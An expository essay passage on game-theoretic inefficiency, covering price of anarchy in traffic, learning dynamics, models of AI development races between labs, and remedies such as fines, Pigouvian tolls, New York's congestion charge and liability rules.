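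Step 3 needs b to be at least zero, and Piliouras and colleagues point out that real delays can break this rule. If a machine takes one second for its first job and two for each later one, because it has to cool down in between, x jobs take 2x − 1 seconds. The delay is positive for one or more jobs, but b is −1. They show that once b can be negative, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. In one of their games, with a value chosen for its one parameter, two users each choose A or B. If they choose the same option, each has a delay of 101. If the first chooses A and the second B, each has a delay of 100, and if the first chooses B and the second A, each has a delay of 1. The last two outcomes are both equilibria, so the price of anarchy is 100 and the price of stability is 1.

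### What real roads lose

The bound is a worst case, and even Pigou's roads reach it at only one level of traffic. With half as many drivers, they can all take the narrow road without loss, and the ratio is 1. With twice as many, half of them use the wide road at equilibrium, and the ratio is 2/1.75, or about 1.14. With five times as many, it is about 1.05. A network can therefore look efficient in light traffic and in very heavy traffic, and be least efficient in between.

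Youn, Gastner and Jeong (2008), in *Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, computed the ratio for the street maps of Boston, London and New York. The ratio also varied with the amount of traffic, reaching about 1.3 in Boston at its worst. They found a few streets whose closure would shorten journeys, as Braess's example suggests. The model assumes drivers are in equilibrium, so these results describe journeys by perfectly informed drivers.

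In *How Bad Is Selfish Routing in Practice?*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) tracked the actual journeys of thousands of students in Singapore on their way to school and estimated a price of anarchy between 1.11 and 1.22. At 1.2, perfect coordination would save a sixth of the travel time. That saving is worthwhile, but a city would have to weigh it against the cost of a system for directing travellers.

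### How common is inefficiency?

Traffic is a favourable case for finding a loss, because every driver slows the others down. Pradeep Dubey studied games more generally in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria* (working paper 1983, journal article 1986). He proved that, for almost all payoffs that vary smoothly with the players' choices, an equilibrium can be efficient (not Pareto-dominated) only if at least one player is at a vertex of their strategy set. For a player who picks a number between 0 and 1, the vertices are 0 and 1. For a player who randomizes over a list of choices, a vertex is a single choice made with certainty.

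Suppose each firm now chooses a degree of haste between 0 and 1, x for A and y for B. A's payoff is 1 + 2x − 2x² − y, and B's is 1 + 2y − 2y² − x. Each firm does best at 1/2 whatever the other does, so both choose 1/2 and each gets 1.

At that point A has raised its haste until the marginal gain is zero, so A would lose almost nothing by lowering x slightly, and B would still benefit. If both firms cut their haste by 0.01, each loses 0.0002 from its own change and gains 0.01 from the other's. Whether the externality is a harm or a benefit, as long as each player's choice affects the other, each can help the other by changing its choice slightly, while losing almost nothing itself.

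With more players, some small joint move still helps everyone unless their interests balance exactly. A zero-sum game has this balance, but even a tiny change to the payoffs usually breaks it, which is why Dubey's theorem applies to "almost all" games rather than all of them.

The argument fails at a vertex because a player there may still have a marginal gain from going further. Someone who has chosen 1 might have preferred 1.5, so pulling back from 1 would be a real sacrifice. Dubey's example can be told as a story about two flatmates, one controlling the heating and the other the lighting. Each has an ideal combination and dislikes being far from it. If both ideals are within the range of the dials, each flatmate sets one dial to suit themselves, and in general both would prefer a compromise on the two settings. But if both want more heat than the boiler can supply, the heating stays at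 its maximum and they disagree only about the light. The equilibrium is then efficient, and it stays efficient if their tastes change slightly.

Being at a vertex makes efficiency possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the original prisoner's dilemma, both firms are at a vertex because they play Fast with certainty. Dubey's theorem therefore allows their equilibrium to be efficient, but it isn't. The theorem also doesn't measure how much is lost, and an inefficient equilibrium can have a price of anarchy of only 1.001.

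Another way to find out how common the problem is is to draw the payoffs at random. Cohen (1998), in *Cooperation and self-interest*, did this for games with finite lists of choices. As the lists grew longer, an equilibrium in fixed choices seemed increasingly likely to be Pareto-dominated, but the probability stayed below a limit less than 1. For two players, the probability is 1/9 with two choices each and about 1/5 with three, and it approaches 0.4 as the lists grow. In Cohen's simulations of two-player games, longer lists also reduced how much cooperation could improve on the best equilibrium and greatly increased how much it could improve on the worst. So which equilibrium players end up in seems to matter more when they have more choices.

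Quattropani and Scarsini gave each player two choices and let the number of players grow. Each payoff is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. In equilibrium no player can gain by switching, so each player's payoff is the larger of two independent draws, which averages 2/3. With n players there are 2ⁿ outcomes, and their formula puts the average payoff in the best one at about 0.815, or 1.22 times the equilibrium average. A randomly chosen outcome would average 0.5, so the equilibrium payoff is a little over half of the way from there to the optimum. When there are several equilibria in fixed choices, they all give nearly the same average, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability coincide. About 37% of these games have no such equilibrium.

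If each payoff is instead either 0 or 1, with equal chances, ties are common and there are very many equilibria. In nearly all of them, about two thirds of the players get 1. In the best equilibrium almost everyone does, and in the worst only 23% do. The price of stability is therefore about 1 and the price of anarchy about 4.4, though a typical equilibrium has a ratio of only 1.5. When a game has many equilibria, a high price of anarchy may describe an outcome that hardly ever happens.

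In these large random games, a low total rarely means that everyone could do better. With payoffs between 0 and 1, another outcome gives a particular player more than the equilibrium does with probability 1/3, and gives all n players more with probability (1/3)ⁿ. There are fewer than 2ⁿ other outcomes, so the probability that at least one Pareto-dominates the equilibrium is below (2/3)ⁿ, which is under 2% for ten players. To reach the higher total, some players would have to lose, and the others would have to compensate them.

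I would not infer much about real life from either set of averages. Races and traffic jams are harmful because the same choice hurts everyone else, and independent random payoffs rule out that pattern. Random games are more useful as a baseline. The two firms' ratio of 3 is far above 1.22, which suggests how much damage a systematic externality can do.

### When equilibria are efficient

Some games have an equilibrium with no such loss. *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* defines a game with common interests as one where a single pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair. The outcome that gives those payoffs is always an equilibrium, since neither player could get more anywhere else, so the price of stability is 1. But the price of anarchy can still be high, as it is in the stag hunt in the table above, which is a game with common interests.

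*Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2018) describes a class of games in which every equilibrium is efficient. In these games, players care about their own actions and how well the others are doing, but not directly about what the others do. Examples include an envious neighbour and a parent who is happy when their child is happy, whatever the reason.

Suppose A's payoff is a, the direct result of A's own action, plus half of B's payoff, and B's payoff is b, the direct result of B's own action, plus half of A's. Solving the two equations gives A a payoff of 4a/3 + 2b/3. Each does best by maximizing their own direct result, which is also best for the other. Now suppose they hate each other, so each subtracts half of the other's payoff instead. A's payoff becomes 4a/3 − 2b/3, and each still does best by maximizing their own direct result. A would like b to be smaller, but no change could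 help both of them, because their payoffs add up to 2(a + b)/3, which is already as large as it can be.

The theorem requires that payoffs respond continuously to other players' payoffs and that the game be coherent. A game is coherent if each combination of actions leads to exactly one set of payoffs and the feedback between players doesn't grow without limit. Both must also hold when some players' payoffs are fixed. If A and B each added twice the other's payoff instead of half, the feedback would grow without limit.

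The prisoner's dilemma must violate one of these conditions. Suppose A's payoff from Safe is a continuous function of B's payoff. It must be 3 when B gets 3. It must be at most 1 when B gets 1, or A would want to leave the equilibrium. When B's payoff is hugely negative, coherence requires A's to be less extreme. So there is a number e, at or below 1, such that A gets e from Safe when B gets e. By symmetry, B also gets e from Safe when A gets e. Then both playing Safe is consistent with payoffs of 3 each and with payoffs of e each, so the game is not coherent.

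Ray and Vohra say that they don't think equilibria are usually efficient, and that their result covers a particular class of games. The two firms' game is outside that class, because B suffers from A skipping its tests and would suffer just as much if A made no money by skipping them.

### Players who never reach equilibrium

All these measures assume that the players are in equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that players who learn from experience may never reach equilibrium, and may do worse than they would have in equilibrium if they don't.

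Their clearest case has two identical roads and many drivers. The delay on each road is xᵖ, where x is the fraction of drivers using it. In equilibrium half the drivers use each road, which is also the best possible outcome, so the price of anarchy is 1. Every day the drivers shift towards the road that was quicker the day before. The odds of choosing the first road are multiplied by e^(−ad), where d is how much longer that road took and a measures how strongly drivers react. With p = 1 and 60% of drivers starting on the first road, its share changes like this.

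| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild reaction (a = 2) | 60% | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Strong reaction (a = 10) | 60% | 16.9% | 99.4% | 0.8% |

The mild drivers settle almost immediately. The strong ones all rush to the road that was empty the day before and jam it, so they take nearly twice as long as they would in equilibrium. The dividing line is a = 2ᵖ⁺¹/p, which is 4 when p = 1. As a grows past this, the drivers' total time approaches 2ᵖ times the optimum. For p = 4 that is 16 times the optimum, even though the game's only equilibrium is optimal.

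How seriously to take this objection depends on how people react. Piliouras and colleagues argue that keeping *a* small enough would require drivers to know how many others there are and how steeply delays rise, and to react less as either increases. The table also assumes that everyone reacts at the same moment and by the same rule, though they cite later work in which mixed populations become chaotic too. The Singapore students, by contrast, took much the same routes from day to day, and few could have saved much time by changing. So the objection seems right in principle, but the one set of field data here goes against it.

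The price of anarchy can also overstate the loss when players learn. The limit of 5/2 for a small number of players comes from examples like this one. Three users each choose between a short route and a long one. Each has a delay of 2 if all take the short route, and 5 if all take the long route. All taking the long route is an equilibrium, but only because a user who switched alone would still have a delay of 5. The short route's advantage grows by 2 for each other user who takes it, so it is the better choice if there is any chance that another user will take it. Users who learn will therefore leave the bad equilibrium and not return. Piliouras and colleagues prove that the standard worst cases are all unstable in this way.

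One repair is to weight each equilibrium by how often learners reach it. In the game where one equilibrium has a cost of 100 per user and the other has a cost of 1, learners who start from a random point mostly reach the lower-cost one, and their average cost is at most twice the optimum. The weighted ratio still depends on where zero is set on the cost scale, so the first objection applies to it too.

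Learners have no regret if, in the long run, they do at least as well as they would have done by sticking to any single choice. Many learning algorithms guarantee this. Piliouras and colleagues construct games in which all the players have no regret even though they play a strictly dominated choice in every round, which no equilibrium would allow. This cannot happen in the original game between the two firms, because there are only two choices and Fast beats Safe by at least 1 in every round. If a firm kept playing Safe in a tenth of rounds, for example, its average payoff would be at least 0.1 lower than if it had always played Fast. Firms that learn without regret therefore end up playing Fast almost all the time, and lose as much as they would in equilibrium.

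## Work out the equilibrium when safety slows a competitor down

A race model derives the gain from skipping tests, which the table for the two firms takes as given. Precautions require time or money, so a competitor that takes more of them is less likely to finish first. Solving the model shows how much safety each competitor gives up in equilibrium.

### Giving up safety for a better chance of winning

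The best-known model of this kind is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman), a 2013 technical report that became a journal article in 2016. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect the probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster.

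A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When μ is high, skill decides the race, because dropping all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, since developers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Suppose also that all the teams choose the same s, and one considers lowering its own s by a small amount ε.

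1. The team's score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain is εse/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n. In that case its AI is now less likely to work, which costs ε/n.
4. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so s = μ/(en). If that comes to more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

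With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team's expected payoff is 1/4, because it wins half the time and its AI then works half the time. If both chose full safety, each would still win half the time, for an expected payoff of 1/2. The equilibrium is therefore Pareto-dominated, with a price of anarchy of 2. With five teams, s falls to 1/5 and the price of anarchy rises to 5. In both cases, each team gives up safety to get ahead but gains no advantage because the others do the same.

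### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weaker teams take bigger risks. A team with capability x chooses a safety level s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

If everyone knows everything, only the gap Δ between the two strongest teams matters. Suppose the strongest team chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the second team must choose a safety level below s − Δ, and its AI would then work with at most that probability. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, which means less safety when its lead is narrower.

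The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More enmity always raises the risk, and a greater weight on capability always lowers it. More teams usually raise it too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

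Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. This result, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues, depends on each team choosing its safety level only once. A team that learns it is slightly behind can respond only by taking more risk. It can't use what it knows to hold a rival to a slower pace, because no team moves again.

### Two firms that can slow down at any time

Fudenberg and Koh let the firms move more than once. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a development speed between 0 and 1, and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions' readiness, advances on its own at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard λ, the rate at which disaster strikes per unit of time. A disaster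 permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and falls at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Because α is greater than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Future profits are discounted at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, two firms level at the threshold advance with it at speed g. If one firm falls behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses whether to wait. They mainly look for equilibria in which speeds depend only on the current positions and each firm's plan is its best response from every position, including positions it does not expect to reach. When λ is constant above the threshold, there are three regions.

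- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has the firms pace together forever.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

When the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, the same cut-offs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant λ that would give racing the same value as the growing hazard does.

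In this example, α − β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and r = 0.3, with time measured in years. The firms start level at the threshold, each earning 1 a year. If both pace, profits grow at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year with no risk, so pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 to each. If both race, profits grow at 0.2 a year but may end at any moment, so racing is worth 1/(0.3 + λ − 0.2) = 1/(0.1 + λ) to each. Each firm prefers both pacing to both racing if λ is above 0.1.

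That is also the lower cut-off, since (1 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.1. The two match because a firm that races forever is always at least level with its rival, so it faces exactly the danger of a joint race and never earns less than it would in one. Each firm can therefore secure the value of racing whatever the other does, and pacing can't last if racing is worth more.

The upper cut-off depends on α, not only on α − β. When α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, it is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

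| Hazard (λ) | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Which is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.67 | 5 | Racing only |
| 0.15 | 4 | 5 | Both |
| 0.25 | 2.86 | 5 | Pacing only |

In the middle row, racing is a bad equilibrium for both firms. Each earns a fifth less than it would if both paced, and neither can recover the loss by slowing down while its rival always races. As in a stag hunt, pacing is also stable once both firms do it.

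In the top row, the firms have no reason to want an agreement to pace, because it would leave each of them 1.67 worse off than racing. But a hazard of 0.05 a year means an even chance of disaster within 14 years. The firms hardly care, because a disaster costs them only profits, and at their discount rate a profit 14 years away is worth less than 2% of the same profit today. People whom a disaster would harm in other ways have good reason to care, although they may also gain from faster progress. The model leaves out both those harms and that gain. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that counted other people's losses would race under fewer conditions.

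Where the firms start also matters. If they are already above the threshold, they have to stand still until it catches up, and they bear the hazard while they wait. Two level firms prefer waiting to racing only if the wait is under about a year when λ = 0.15, or about two years when λ = 0.25. So firms that would have preferred to pace from the beginning may both be better off continuing to race once they have run ahead of the threshold for a while.

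Faster safety progress lowers both cut-offs. If g rose to 0.75, the first would fall from 0.1 to 0.05 and the second from 0.2 to 0.1. The discount rate doesn't affect the cut-offs when the hazard is constant. If the hazard grows as the race goes on, patient firms have more reason to pace, because they give more weight to the dangerous later years.

### Why enough danger can end the race

In the two firms' game, both firms choosing Fast was still an equilibrium even when an accident would badly hurt them both, because neither firm could avoid that loss by choosing Safe alone.

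Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the same logic. Two players each decide when to deploy a system. The first to deploy gains nearly everything, but if the system fails, the catastrophe hits both. Because each player suffers the same harm whoever deploys, that harm cancels when either compares deploying with waiting. A bigger catastrophe therefore makes deployment worse for everyone without giving anyone more reason to wait. This widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

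The result depends on assuming that the rival will accelerate, as Tan acknowledges. The prospect of a shared catastrophe weakens only greed, the motive to accelerate while the rival holds back, but Tan's players act only on fear of falling behind a rival who accelerates. Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that joint restraint is stable if a catastrophe would be bad enough. Tan says the results differ because their model covers the choice before the race begins.

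Fudenberg and Koh also model a race that is already under way, but a high hazard can end theirs because the danger depends on the leading firm's position. Suppose A is slightly ahead and exactly at the threshold, while B is behind and always races. A slows to speed g for a short time t and then races again.

- While A paces, nobody is above the threshold, so A avoids a chance of disaster of about λt.
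- A ends up with (1 − g)t less capability than if it had kept racing, which lowers all its later profits by a fraction of about α(1 − g)t.

Slowing down is worthwhile if λ is above the upper cut-off, (1 − g)α. With λ = 0.25 in the example, A gives up profits at a rate of 0.2 a year to avoid a hazard of 0.25. A Safe firm in the one-shot game does not have this option.

This works only for a firm that is ahead. If two firms are level and one slows alone, the other still pushes the frontier above the threshold, and the slower firm bears the same danger with lower profits. Racing stops being an equilibrium at high hazards because a firm's plan has to be best from every position, including those in which it has a lead. In another version of the model, Fudenberg and Koh require only a Nash equilibrium, in which plans don't have to be best from positions the firms never reach. Joint racing is then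 an equilibrium outcome at any level of danger. So when two firms are level, a high hazard is less reassuring than the third region suggests.

### When firms can hide their progress

In that other version, a firm keeps a new system internal for a lag of length L before deploying it. The system earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed. A firm that abandons pacing can therefore build up a lead for a time L before its rival reacts.

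At low hazards, pacing can't be sustained, however short the lag. At high hazards, it survives any lag. At intermediate hazards, it survives only if the lag L is below a limit. With the numbers above, the limit is about three years when λ = 0.15 but only about six months when λ = 0.11, where pacing is barely better than racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working within each firm could shorten the lag. The theory of repeated games covers the general problem of slow detection.

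Knowing rivals' capabilities made the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it makes the race safer here. The results are compatible because the models differ in when information arrives. In theirs, a team makes a single choice and uses what it knows beforehand to work out how much risk it needs to take. Here, information keeps arriving, so each firm can make its restraint depend on the other's. Which model applies depends on whether a developer has time to respond to what it learns.

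### More competitors

Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) allows more, each dividing limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of that total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause disaster when it arrives.

They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This is Tan's reasoning again, but here it applies only when the field is crowded. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the danger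 reverses at the critical number of firms. According to the Harris School, firms with few competitors may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to reduce the risk.

The effect of adding competitors differs between models. Polborn (2025) finds that the danger arises once there are two competitors, and that adding more makes the players less reckless. In equilibrium, they all choose the same level of activity, and which levels are possible depends only on the most reckless player. I would therefore not treat "fewer competitors are safer" as a general result.

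### How much of the speed comes from wanting to win?

Competitors may hurry because they want profits sooner, because others bear part of the danger, or because they want to beat each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these motives in a model of three AI labs. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its systems more capable. The labs are passing through a "takeoff", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, and a lab that finishes the takeoff earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize.

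Gan asks how much hazard one more month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. The delay lowers the lab's expected payoff by 0.25% through discounting and 2.5% through worse odds of winning the prize, or 2.75% in all. But the lab bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so the month must remove three times as much, about 8.3%. If one rule slowed all the labs together, nobody's odds would change and all the hazard would count, so removing 0.25% would be enough. Of the 8.3%, 0.25 is for discounting, 0.5 for the externality and 7.5 for the contest.

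| | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race but bear all the hazard they add | about 37 months | 33% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all, set to maximize the labs' joint payoff | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe by 63 points, which is 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule. If the labs already bear all the hazard they add, removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the difference. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives every private gain from speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the hazard. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65% of the difference to the contest. If racing carries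 a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest's average share is 44%, and the externality matters more.

These percentages don't measure why real labs hurry. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The contest's share is therefore whatever discounting and the externality can't explain. The calculation does show that those two alone could not produce a race this fast in this model.

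Gan also finds that if safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their speed unchanged, but only to 66% once they responded by racing faster. If instead one lab alone slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The risk would then fall to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution, but Gan's figures suggest that the response may be modest.

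### Assumptions that critics reject

Many people doubt that the first to finish takes everything. RAND describes one view in which rivals invest and imitate until an early lead in AGI disappears, and another in which the leader can entrench its position permanently. This doubt is most serious for Tan's model, where the second player's payoff is about zero. It matters less for Gan's, where a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by only 2.5, and for Fudenberg and Koh's, which has no finishing line. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if the losers also benefit from the prize, the effect is the same as lower enmity, and the teams take fewer risks.

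Another objection, raised by a participant in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model of Armstrong and colleagues, is that a system must be safe in some respects to be effective at all. That seems right, but the model still largely holds if s measures only the precautions beyond those a working product needs. Competition threatens those extra precautions because a team can drop them and still win.

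Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner's precautions matter. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same assumption, though its author concedes in the comments that a loser's unsafe system might cause a catastrophe too. Joint restraint would then be the only equilibrium at high enough levels of danger, because a player that holds back removes some of the danger even if its rival doesn't. The same was true when each Fast firm caused its own accident.

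It is harder to say how bad a disaster would be for the people who decide. In both Armstrong's model and Fudenberg and Koh's, a disaster leaves the competitors with nothing, which is no worse than never having competed. In the essay, it can be much worse. Suppose a rival has paused, and building the system brings a gain of W with probability 1 − p and a loss of D with probability p. Pausing is then better if p is above W/(W + D). If the loss is nine times the gain, pausing is better when the chance of disaster is above 10%, and if it is 99 times the gain, when the chance is above 1%. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect this threshold, because the rival isn't racing. One commenter replied that W could be huge for a leader who expects the technology to prevent ageing and death. The author answered that most people in government don't think that way, but allowed that the heads of AI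 companies might.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the safety threshold advances at speed g even while both firms pause, which is just as doubtful. If safety researchers need the newest systems to work on, a pause would slow them too. As g approaches zero in the example, pacing becomes standing still, and its value falls from 5 to 3.33. Both cut-offs double, the lower to 0.2 and the upper to 0.4. A hazard of 0.15 would have sustained pacing before, but of the two, only racing would now be stable.

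Competition does not necessarily make firms move too fast. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of moving first can push firms to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may instead wait to learn from a rival's experiment at no risk to themselves, and then too few enter to maximize their joint profit.

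## Change the payoffs with fines, liability, tolls and promised payments

In the original game each firm already makes its best choice, so good advice won't change what the firms do. Someone has to change the payoffs. A government can lower the payoff from Fast with a fine, a toll or a duty to pay damages, and anyone with money can raise the payoff from Safe by promising to pay firms that choose it.

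### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a regulator catches a Fast firm with probability q and fines it F. This lowers every payoff from Fast by qF on average, so greed falls from 2 to 2 − qF and fear from 1 to 1 − qF. Safe becomes dominant only if qF is larger than both the original greed and the original fear, which here means above 2. A regulator that catches one Fast firm in four therefore needs a fine above 8.

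| Expected fine (qF) | Greed | Fear | Game | Equilibria in fixed choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both Fast |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Chicken | One Fast, one Safe |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | No dilemma | Both Safe |

An expected fine of 1.5 removes fear but not greed, so one firm still races. The racing firm gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, while the Safe firm gets 0. Without the fine, both would race and get 1 each. The fine therefore leaves the Safe firm worse off, and it stays Safe only because racing too would bring it 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

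A fine that is too small does less harm in the game with eleven firms, where a firm gains 1 by choosing Fast over Safe, plus 0.1 for each other firm that is Safe. With an expected fine of 1.5, Fast is better only when more than five others are Safe, so the industry settles with five or six Safe firms. If there are six, each Safe firm gets 1.5 and each Fast firm gets 1.9, all more than the 1 they got when everyone was Fast. To make all eleven Safe, the expected fine must again exceed 2, the gain from being the only Fast firm.

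The rule treats q as fixed, but an inspector may decide each day whether to audit. In the inspection game near the start, the inspector audits a fifth of the time, and the firm loses 5 if caught. If the legislature doubles that penalty to 10, the inspector audits half as often, and the firm still cheats a third of the time, because at that rate the inspector does equally well whether or not it audits. Suppose the inspector could instead commit to auditing slightly more than a fifth of the time under the old penalty, whatever it expected to find. The firm would then always comply, and the inspector's average loss would fall from 1 to about 0.2. So a bigger fine may achieve less than a fixed budget for inspections.

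### Charging for the harm

A fine is meant to stop an activity, while a Pigouvian charge, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, equals the harm the activity causes and so lets it go ahead when the gain is larger than the harm. In the original game, going Fast always harms the rival more than it benefits the firm, so a Pigouvian charge makes Safe dominant, just as a large fine does.

The two differ when T is 7. The total is then highest with one firm Fast and the other Safe, which an expected fine above 4 would prevent. Under a charge equal to the harm, the first firm to go Fast pays the 3 that its rival loses and keeps 4, more than the 3 it would get from Safe. The second would pay 6 and end up with −5, so it stays Safe and gets 0. The firms reach the best total without a regulator deciding which of them may go Fast. This total counts only the firms' payoffs, so if customers are also at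 risk, the charge has to include the harm to them.

On Pigou's two roads, the right toll for the narrow road is worth half an hour, because at the best split each driver on it delays the others by a total of half an hour. If a fraction x of the drivers take the narrow road, its travel time plus toll is equivalent to x + 1/2 hours, compared with 1 hour on the wide road. Drivers therefore divide evenly, and the average journey falls to 45 minutes.

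Yet the toll alone leaves no driver better off. Those on the wide road still take an hour, and those on the narrow road take half an hour and pay a toll equivalent to another half hour. The whole gain is in the toll revenue, which is worth 15 minutes per driver when averaged over both roads. Everyone gains that amount if the city shares the revenue equally, but nobody gains if the city wastes it.

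Tolls can also fix Braess's network. A toll worth 22.5 minutes on the new link would limit its traffic to 500 drivers, the number a planner would choose, because the link route and the old routes would then both total 67.5 minutes with the toll included.

### New York's congestion charge

In January 2025 New York City began charging vehicles to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street. According to *Impact of New York City's Congestion Pricing Program*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a car pays $9 for each day it enters at peak hours, trucks and buses pay between $14.40 and $21.60, and the charge is $0.75 per taxi trip and $1.50 per rideshare trip. The charge for cars will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031, according to 6sqft's *One year of congestion pricing in NYC, 27 million fewer vehicles*.

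The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which collects the toll, counted 27 million fewer vehicles entering the zone in the first year, a fall of 11%. The MTA compared against traffic from October 2023, adjusted for the season, according to slides published by the Transportation Research Board. This comparison can't separate the effect of the toll from the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime.

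Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, used Google Maps data and comparisons with other cities to estimate how New York's traffic would have moved without the toll, and found that speeds in the zone rose by 11%. An earlier version, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, had put the rise at 15%. The MTA's own figure is lower. CiTTi Magazine reports from the MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) that speeds were 4.6% higher than a year before, but this average includes exempt roads and doesn't account for what traffic would otherwise have done. Morning peak traffic moved 23% faster at the crossings into the zone.

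Cook and colleagues also found faster traffic outside the zone, mostly on roads that lead to it. Untolled trips far outnumber tolled ones, so their small time savings make up most of the gain to drivers. The earlier version of the study estimated that gain at $14.3 million a week or more, before counting any use of the revenue. New York has therefore done better than Pigou's roads, where nobody gains until the revenue is returned. One reason is that delay rises steeply when streets are nearly full, so removing a few cars speeds up many others. The revised study found little effect on air quality, spending or the number of pedestrians.

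Some of the gain goes to people who weren't driving. *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026) compared ambulance response times on either side of the zone's boundary, because the fire department had meanwhile ordered crews to take patients to the nearest hospital, which would have distorted a simpler comparison. Response times fell by a minute, according to *New York's congestion pricing shaved a minute off ambulance response times* (Gioino, 2026).

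These results show that a charge can move a real equilibrium in the right direction, but not that $9 is the right amount. Drivers pay the same whether they drive two blocks inside the zone or circle all afternoon, so the toll only roughly matches the delay they cause.

### Liability

A toll is charged before anyone knows whether harm will follow, while liability applies afterwards, when a court decides who pays. In 1973 the economist John Prather Brown analysed accidents as a game between the injurer and the victim, since both can often take precautions.

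Suppose an accident would cost a customer 100. The firm can test its product at a cost of 3, and the customer can use it carefully at a cost of 1. The probability of an accident depends on whether each takes these precautions.

| | Customer careful | Customer careless |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 2% | 6% |
| Firm skips tests | 10% | 16% |

The total expected cost is lowest, at 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, when both take precautions. Whether they do depends on the rule for damages.

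| Rule | Firm | Customer | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm never pays | Skips tests | Careful | 11 |
| The firm always pays (strict liability) | Tests | Careless | 9 |
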